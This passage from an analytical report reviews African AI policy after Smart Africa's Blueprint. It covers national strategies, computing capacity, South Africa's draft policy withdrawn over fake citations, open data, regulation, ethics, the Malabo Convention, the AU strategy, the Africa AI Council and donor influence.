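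African governments were still making a similar promise in 2025, when they committed themselves in the Africa Declaration to computing facilities in all regions of the continent, with regional data centres on a high-speed network. A year later, participants in the OECD's workshop named limited computing and internet access among their most consistent problems. Money is part of the problem, but a few companies also dominate the market for advanced chips, and geopolitics affects who can buy them.

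Individual countries have made some progress. Senegal has a national data centre for public bodies, and Tunisia is building cloud infrastructure with the Chinese company Huawei. Foreign partners also donate computing time. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* mentions 1.5 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, through the Italian computing centre Cineca. That equals about 170 chips running non-stop for a year, which is valuable for research groups but small for a continent. African users also depend on a foreign partner to renew the offer.

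Sedola and colleagues favour home-grown AI partly because it would reduce reliance on foreign platforms. Governments have since begun to build their own language models. Egyptian public bodies already use Karnak, an Arabic model, to process documents. Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English, but gives priority to good data and specialised models because the largest models cost so much to train. The OECD concludes that neither building everything nor buying everything is practical for most African countries. It suggests combining local data with a few well-chosen models, which would need far less computing power than full independence.

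### Which countries now have strategies

The number of national AI strategies has grown quickly since the Blueprint came out. The OECD's list, as of April 2026, has 18 entries for adopted strategies, but Zimbabwe appears twice, under 2023 and 2026. That leaves 17 countries:

| Period | Countries |
|---|---|
| Before the Blueprint | Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2020) |
| 2022–2023 | Rwanda, Tunisia, Ghana, Benin, Senegal |
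| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria |
| 2023 or 2026 | Zimbabwe |

Lesotho's inclusion is doubtful, because the OECD also lists it among the countries still working on a strategy. Without it, the total is 16. Either way, fewer than a third of the African Union's 55 members had a strategy.

Fourteen or fifteen of these strategies came after the Blueprint, but that alone does not show that it influenced them. Governments had other reasons to act, including ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and other sources of advice. Mentions of the Blueprint are easier to find at the continental level. The Africa Declaration mentions it, as does a paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and researchers. *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* names the Blueprint among the frameworks that have guided Africa's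 common approach.

After the Blueprint, Smart Africa's secretariat moved on to a pilot phase, according to *Leveraging AI to address climate change challenges in Africa*, a session description for its own conference, the Transform Africa Summit. The secretariat was using the Blueprint to give member states technical support with their strategies, run workshops and plan a competition for start-ups. The description does not name the states.

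Ghana, Rwanda and Tunisia are the countries whose national AI strategies the Blueprint is most likely to have influenced. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, helped all three develop their strategies between 2020 and 2022, with GIZ and Smart Africa among its partners. Some of that work began before the Blueprint was published, so the same advisers may have shaped both the strategies and the Blueprint. Smart Africa's involvement is therefore better evidence that the organisation influenced the strategies than that the Blueprint did.

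### South Africa's policy

South Africa, which led the work on the Blueprint, still had no national AI policy in early December 2026. It published a policy framework in 2024, and the cabinet approved a full draft for public comment on 25 March 2026. The government published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond.

The consultation ended early. ITWeb reported that the news site News24 had found that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy and admitted that the false references had damaged its credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he thought the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included.

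In June the cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the draft. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, by then minister in the presidency, announced the decision, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). She had earlier promoted the Blueprint as communications minister.

Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version of the country's AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, and that public comment will begin only after that. Parliament knows little about its contents. According to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), the officials rewriting the policy told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them. The MPs were also considering a proposal for a separate AI law. On 1 December, Whitehead (2026)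 argued in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* that the delay could at least produce a better policy.

The false references strengthen the case for training civil servants, because a simple source check would have caught them. They do not discredit the Blueprint's advice, which South Africa had not yet put into a finished policy.

### A plan without budgets or deadlines

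The most serious objection to the Blueprint's advice on strategies is that governments cannot tell from it what to do first, what the work will cost or whether a strategy is working. The recommendations have no budgets or deadlines. The clearest priority is for countries without a data protection law to pass one. The only concrete measure of success is for research quality, based on how often other researchers cite a country's work. Citations are a reasonable measure for a university, but governments can learn little from them about whether farmers or patients benefit.

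Sedola and colleagues write that there is "no one-size-fits-all plan in Africa", which is a good reason not to give every government the same budget or timetable. A country with several research universities can start in a different place from one where most schools lack electricity.

The Blueprint's lack of detail is harder to defend for joint projects than for national ones. Member states would develop the pan-African cloud and regional funds together, so Smart Africa could have proposed a lead country, a range of costs and a date for the inventory of computing capacity. Even the roadmap for sharing public data calls for "a pre-defined number of conferences and workshops" without giving the number.

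The Blueprint could also have advised countries on the order of work, despite their differences, by describing several starting points and listing a few first steps for each. It could have included common indicators too, since governments can count the same things while setting different targets. For example, they could track how many AI graduates stay in the country, or how many public agencies still use an AI service after its pilot ends.

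Priorities matter more because the Blueprint has two different ambitions. One chapter advises African countries to look for "a profitable niche", but the conclusions encourage them to become "rising stars" like Singapore, Israel, Ireland and Finland. A country might fill a niche with good local data and a small group of specialists, but to become a rising star it needs investment that is large for its size, or a steady output of valuable research.

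Adding figures alone would not have solved the problem. The Africa Declaration set its fund at $60 billion, and nine months later it was still unclear who would pay. A useful budget would have needed to divide the costs among governments, donors and companies, which is difficult for an alliance that cannot make its members contribute. But governments with little money most need a short, ranked list of priorities. The OECD found in 2026 that countries with strategies were still struggling to carry them out because public budgets were tight and foreign aid was falling.

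## Data, regulation, ethics and common African policy

Governments that cannot afford large computing projects still hold data that AI developers need. The Blueprint recommends that they treat this data as a public asset. Ministries would publish datasets such as maps and crop surveys in formats ready for training AI, as open data that anyone may use. Local companies could then build services without collecting all the data themselves. The Blueprint also proposes a regional technical committee to set common standards, so that developers can combine data from several countries.

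According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), 25 African countries already had national open data portals in 2019. But the OECD found in 2026 that much of the information needed for farming AI was scattered, undigitised or in unsuitable formats, and that institutions were sometimes unwilling or unable to share what they had. Declaring data a public asset costs a government almost nothing, but digitising records and keeping them up to date takes staff and money every year.

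### Phone records, satellite images and company data

The Blueprint also recommends using "non-traditional" data, meaning data produced for another purpose. Satellite images can show the state of crops, and mobile phone records can show how people move during an epidemic. This data already exists, so using it can be much cheaper than running a new survey.

However, reusing data can conflict with data protection. Sedola and colleagues note that under the usual principles, an organisation may reuse personal data only if the new purpose is similar to the original one. A phone company keeps call records to run its network and bill its customers, which has little to do with tracking an epidemic. Their main solution is to anonymise the data, since the principles don't cover anonymous data. This works well for totals, such as the number of phones that moved between two districts, but less well for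 the movements of individual phones, because a few times and places can be enough to identify someone.

Companies own much of this data, and the Blueprint describes several ways to get them to share it:

- Data philanthropy, in which a company shares its own data for public benefit
- Data markets, where companies can exchange data
- Data collectives or cooperatives, which pool data for a whole field, such as the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health

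Governments could encourage companies to share data with tax breaks or certificates of compliance. Sharing would still be voluntary, so a company could stop when its owners or plans change. A health ministry that builds an epidemic warning system on donated phone records would need a long contract, and it may then be simpler to pay for the data.

### A shared African data space

Sedola and colleagues propose a shared data space for the whole continent, modelled on the European Data Spaces, which the European Commission was still designing at the time. The Commission wanted to make better use of public data for research, help individuals share their data voluntarily, and set up structures through which organisations could exchange data.

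The EU already had a common data protection law, the GDPR, which set the same basic rules for hospitals and laboratories in every member state. The Blueprint does not discuss this advantage in this context. A Kenyan hospital and a Ghanaian laboratory would have had to satisfy two different national laws, and some African countries had no data protection law.

Federated learning, which the Blueprint mentions briefly, could avoid part of the problem. Several hospitals train a shared AI model, each on its own patient records, and send back only the changes to the model, so the records never leave the hospital. The hospitals would still have to record their data in the same way and agree on who may use the finished model.

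### Who benefits from open data?

The main objection to open data is that the largest foreign companies may benefit most. They can download an African dataset as easily as a local start-up can, and they have far more computing power and staff to turn it into a product. African users might then have to pay for a service trained on their own languages. In Whitehead's *'Not Even a Producer of Data'* (2026), the researcher Yves Kokou argues that African countries should not settle for being consumers of AI, or even producers of data. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes American and Chinese activity in Africa as "something of a digital land grab", citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres.

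Newer licences partly address this problem. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), from the University of Pretoria, gives easier terms to users in Africa and other developing countries. Users elsewhere must share benefits with the communities the data comes from. According to the OECD, Masakhane's language researchers also try to share benefits with speakers of the languages they work on.

Such a licence is hard to enforce, because an outsider can rarely tell which datasets a company used to train a model. It also makes data harder to combine, and some advocates of open data would not call it open, since its terms differ between users. Governments can use different licences for different kinds of data. Weather records and maps could be free to all, while recordings of a small language community could carry conditions that its speakers have agreed to.

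### When to pass a law

Sedola and colleagues hold that technology moves faster than law. They argue that too much regulation stifles innovation, while too little leaves people unprotected and destroys their trust. They therefore want governments to pass new rules only for a specific problem that neither the market nor soft law can solve. Soft law means guidelines, codes of conduct and standards that set expectations but that the state cannot directly enforce, whereas hard law is binding.

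The Blueprint lists three areas where hard law is probably the only option:

- Copyright and patents, which protect AI systems as software
- A legal regime that promotes investment and technology transfer, protects intellectual property and requires accountability
- Unfair competition law and other existing law on the use of AI, which needs strong government enforcement

The Blueprint's list mainly protects the people who make and sell AI. It includes intellectual property twice, but the only item that protects the people affected by AI is "accountability", which the Blueprint does not explain.

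Data protection is missing from the list, but the Blueprint calls a common data protection regulation "a key precondition" for reducing the risks of AI in its conclusions. The Blueprint may have left it off the list as a law about data rather than AI, but in practice the two are hard to separate. If a hospital gives patients' records to an AI developer without asking them, data protection law is their most obvious defence. Governments would do better to follow the Blueprint's conclusions on this point than its list.

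Waiting for the market to fail before regulating is also a problem where people have no other provider to turn to. Some of the Blueprint's own examples of risky automated decisions concern housing and social security. A person wrongly refused a benefit cannot apply to another government the way a customer can switch from a bad translation app. In such cases the market offers no protection to begin with, and a voluntary code gives the person no right to an answer.

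Like the Blueprint, the OECD's 2026 advice does not recommend that African countries rush to pass a comprehensive AI law, and it supports supervised experiments. But it rejects the trade-off between regulation and innovation as a "false dichotomy", because companies can plan better when the rules are predictable. It also uses a different test for when to be strict, a risk-based approach in which rules tighten as the possible harm grows. AI in courts, hospitals or biometric identification would therefore face more oversight than low-risk uses.

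This test is better than the Blueprint's because regulators can apply it before anyone has been hurt. It is also harder to apply, since they must decide how much risk is acceptable, and most African regulators still lack the skills to assess AI. The OECD suggests that governments first improve and enforce their existing laws on data, consumers and cybersecurity. Data protection laws are still enforced unevenly, so a new AI law could easily be enforced unevenly too.

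Foreign AI systems are the hardest case for either approach. The OECD mentions taxes on locally earned revenue and conditions on market access, but calls the available tools limited. A small country that sets conditions alone may lose the service, which is one practical reason for African states to agree on rules together.

### Sandboxes, standards and public purchasing

Outside its three areas for hard law, the Blueprint prefers more flexible tools, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real users under a regulator's supervision. Sedola and colleagues report that Mauritius was already using sandboxes to carry out its AI strategy. Senegal's start-up policy includes one, but it was not yet running when the OECD reported in 2026.

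Sandboxes suit a new technology because the regulator learns along with the company. But they take up a lot of officials' time for a few firms, and they cannot replace binding law. If an experimental loan app leaks its users' bank details, the users need a legal right to compensation and the regulator needs the power to stop the trial.

Technical standards are another option. The Blueprint mentions more than thirty AI standards from the engineers' association IEEE, some still in development. It also mentions an African standards strategy that IEEE was preparing with Smart Africa and the African Organisation for Standardisation. A company can ignore a voluntary standard unless a customer makes compliance a condition of purchase.

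Governments are large customers, so public purchasing may be the strongest of these tools. The Blueprint cites the United Kingdom's ten principles for buying AI. A ministry could refuse to buy any system whose supplier will not explain how it works or allow an independent test, usually without waiting for a new AI law. The African Union strategy goes further and recommends regulatory standards for public procurement of AI.

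Sedola and colleagues overstate the size of this market. They write that governments buy $9 trillion of AI a year, which is more than 130 times the $67.9 billion that, according to the African Union's strategy, companies worldwide invested in AI in 2020. The $9 trillion figure is much closer to estimates of everything governments buy. The argument does not depend on this figure, since even a small buyer can set conditions in its own contracts.

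### Ethics

The Blueprint draws on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation for its ethical principles. The panel wanted people to be able to get an explanation of an AI system's decisions, and humans to remain accountable for its use. It also called for audits and certification to check that systems meet engineering and ethical standards, and said that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

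The Blueprint warns that ethical terms such as "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places, and that people's politics and economic circumstances also affect what they expect. A study of 84 sets of AI guidelines found that many share principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but people can agree on these words and still disagree about what they require.

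People in the same country can also reasonably disagree about what is fair. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one region are likely to repay, but only 60% in another. If a bank lends to everyone likely to repay, it will approve a smaller share of applicants in the second region. To approve the same share in both, it must refuse some applicants who are likely to repay in the first region or accept some who aren't in the second.

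The warning does not undermine the UN panel's duties, because most of them concern procedure. A government can require a bank to explain its decisions without deciding which lending policy is fair. The Blueprint recommends wider participation in response to the disagreement. It asks companies to write their guidelines with users around the world, and calls for more Africans on ethics councils, where Europeans and Americans hold most of the seats.

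Sedola and colleagues do not turn the duties into rules, but a government could begin with its own agencies:

| Duty | What a government could do now | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable decisions | Give written reasons when an AI system contributes to refusing a benefit | How much technical detail to include |
| Human accountability | Name an official responsible for each system | When the official must overrule the system |
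| Audits and certification | Require independent tests in purchase contracts | Who can do the tests, and against which standard |
| No machine decisions over life and death | Ban them in police and military rules | Whether the ban covers medical emergencies |

Audits would be the hardest to introduce, because they need specialists whom few regulators employ. Giving written reasons and naming an official are mostly administrative tasks. Neither is much use unless people have somewhere to complain, and the Blueprint offers little help with that.

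### The Malabo Convention

The Blueprint's main example of a common African law is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention), which AU leaders adopted in 2014. Sedola and colleagues write that 14 countries had signed it, but signing only shows a government's support. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it needed 15 ratifications to take effect.

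The African Union's Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data protection reached the 15 ratifications it needed and entered into force on 8 June 2023, nine years after its adoption. It binds at least 15 of the AU's 55 members. This is progress since 2021, but still far from the common data protection regulation that the Blueprint called for.

The convention is older than most current AI policy, but it is relevant to AI because it requires each party to set up an independent data protection authority and gives people some protection against important decisions made about them entirely by computer. It binds the countries that have ratified it to part of what the UN panel recommended. Whether it helps anyone depends on national laws and how well the authorities enforce them.

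### The African Union's strategy

The Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, briefly mentions the Blueprint as an earlier initiative. Its chapter on education also shares a sentence with the Blueprint that begins "Reviewing the curricula in the education system, starting from" and suggests basic coding in primary schools. Unless both documents took this passage from a third source, it was copied from the Blueprint. The strategy also repeats a forecast from the Blueprint that AI could double economic growth by 2035, but credits it to PwC instead of Accenture.

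The Blueprint and the African Union give much of the same policy advice, including national strategies, sandboxes, open data and cooperation between African countries. The African Union is more systematic about law. It wants governments to start by enforcing and amending existing laws, including those on data, consumer protection, competition and access to information. It then wants them to look for gaps, such as protection for gig workers or approval of AI as a medical device, and adopt new rules according to risk.

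It also adds institutions and duties that the Blueprint lacks:

- Independent bodies to oversee AI and give people redress
- Public registers of AI systems in use, with details of incidents and how to complain
- A regional ethics board to review plans for new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies
- An annual conference on AI safety and security

The registers are probably the most useful of these for ordinary people, who cannot challenge a system they don't know about. The ethics board would be harder to make effective. Companies outside Africa develop most large AI systems, and an African board could review those systems only if the companies agreed or governments made a review a condition of access to their markets.

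The strategy also covers risks that had become more prominent since 2021, such as deepfakes, and gives more attention to surveillance, children's safety and data centres' water use. Like the Blueprint, it is not binding. Some governments are working in smaller groups. According to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026), a draft strategy for the East African Community was before its ministers in November 2026. A few neighbouring states may agree on details sooner than 55 can, but several regional strategies could leave companies with several sets of rules.

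### The Africa AI Council

Sedola and colleagues wanted African governments to coordinate their policies and learn from one another. They also proposed independent national and continental advisory councils on AI ethics. Smart Africa's Africa AI Council, set up in November 2025, has taken on part of this role, making recommendations but without the power to pass laws.

Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union chose the council's 15 members from more than 400 applications, according to allAfrica. Seven are the ministers responsible for digital policy in Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. South Africa, the Blueprint's champion, has no minister on the council. The eight independent members are Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, one executive each from Google, Microsoft,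 Orange and InstaDeep, the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, and the head of a Tunisian technology news site.

The members are "independent" of governments, but several work for organisations with a direct interest in African AI policy, and none represents a trade union or consumer group. The council is therefore quite different from the independent ethics bodies in the Blueprint, although its ministers can take recommendations back to their governments.

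The council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to support them. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes short "sprints" in which officials, researchers, companies and others work on a single question from one of the groups. The sprints are close to the exchange between countries that the Blueprint recommended, and their narrow focus makes them more likely than a large conference to produce usable advice. The organisers have not said when the sprints will start or how they will choose participants.

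### Foreign companies and donors

Critics worry that companies and donors have too much influence on African AI policy. The Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment* points out that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy, while GIZ, the European Union and others support work on AI and data governance across the continent. Its clearest example of lobbying comes from Brazil, where the government took content recommendation algorithms out of the high-risk category of its AI bill in 2025 after pressure from American companies. The article argues, plausibly, that African governments are more vulnerable because they have less regulatory capacity, but it gives no African example of lobbying that changed a particular rule.

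In a related criticism, Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* argues that the AU strategy, by treating foreign technology companies as "development partners", puts them on an equal footing with the governments that should regulate them. This reading is not entirely fair, because the strategy's call for action addresses the private sector and development partners under separate headings, and elsewhere it recommends that states set up independent oversight.

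Microsoft and Intel contributed to the Blueprint, which recommends soft law wherever possible, an approach that would suit most technology companies. But public bodies with no products to sell have also advised against hurried AI laws, so the recommendation does not prove that the companies influenced the document. The Blueprint deserves credit for naming its contributors, but readers could judge their influence for themselves if Smart Africa had also published the contributors' comments.

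Defenders of foreign support can point to Rwanda. A researcher writing for University College Dublin found that Rwanda's AI policy fits the country's own economic and social goals, despite the advice from abroad. iAfrica's account of the research contrasts Rwanda's emphasis on local control with Ghana's greater openness to foreign investment. The two governments had similar outside help but made different choices, which suggests that donors did not simply dictate the results. Donors may still have affected which options the governments considered.

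Donors also fund work that might not otherwise happen. GIZ (2025) supported a policy playbook with the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network. The playbook compares AI policy in seven countries, five of them African, which is the kind of exchange the Blueprint called for. But all seven are partners of GIZ's AI programme, so the donor's choice of partners also determined which countries' experience the playbook covers.

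The Africa AI Council raises the most direct conflict of interest. According to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*, the Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan company Qhala to help develop the council's strategic plan, and the foundation's Africa director later joined the council. The council says it will concentrate on African priorities such as health, education and agriculture, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). It still needs rules on conflicts of interest. For example, members could publish their financial interests and step aside when a recommendation would affect their employer.

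The Pan African Review accepts that outside funding can help and does not want to end it. It recommends that governments pay for their own regulators, make companies disclose their lobbying and publish the full terms of AI partnerships. It also wants countries to agree on shared standards so that they do not compete for investment by weakening their rules. This last proposal is a good argument for the joint policy that the Blueprint favours, though with stronger law than the Blueprint envisaged.

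Kiito Shilongo, a policy fellow at Mozilla, told Techpoint Africa that policy written without the people it is supposed to protect may be a greater danger than foreign influence. A separate Africa Public Interest AI Council took up this problem in October 2026. It will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*) and examine how AI policies affect democracy ahead of Kenya's 2027 election (Whitehead, *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa*, 2026).
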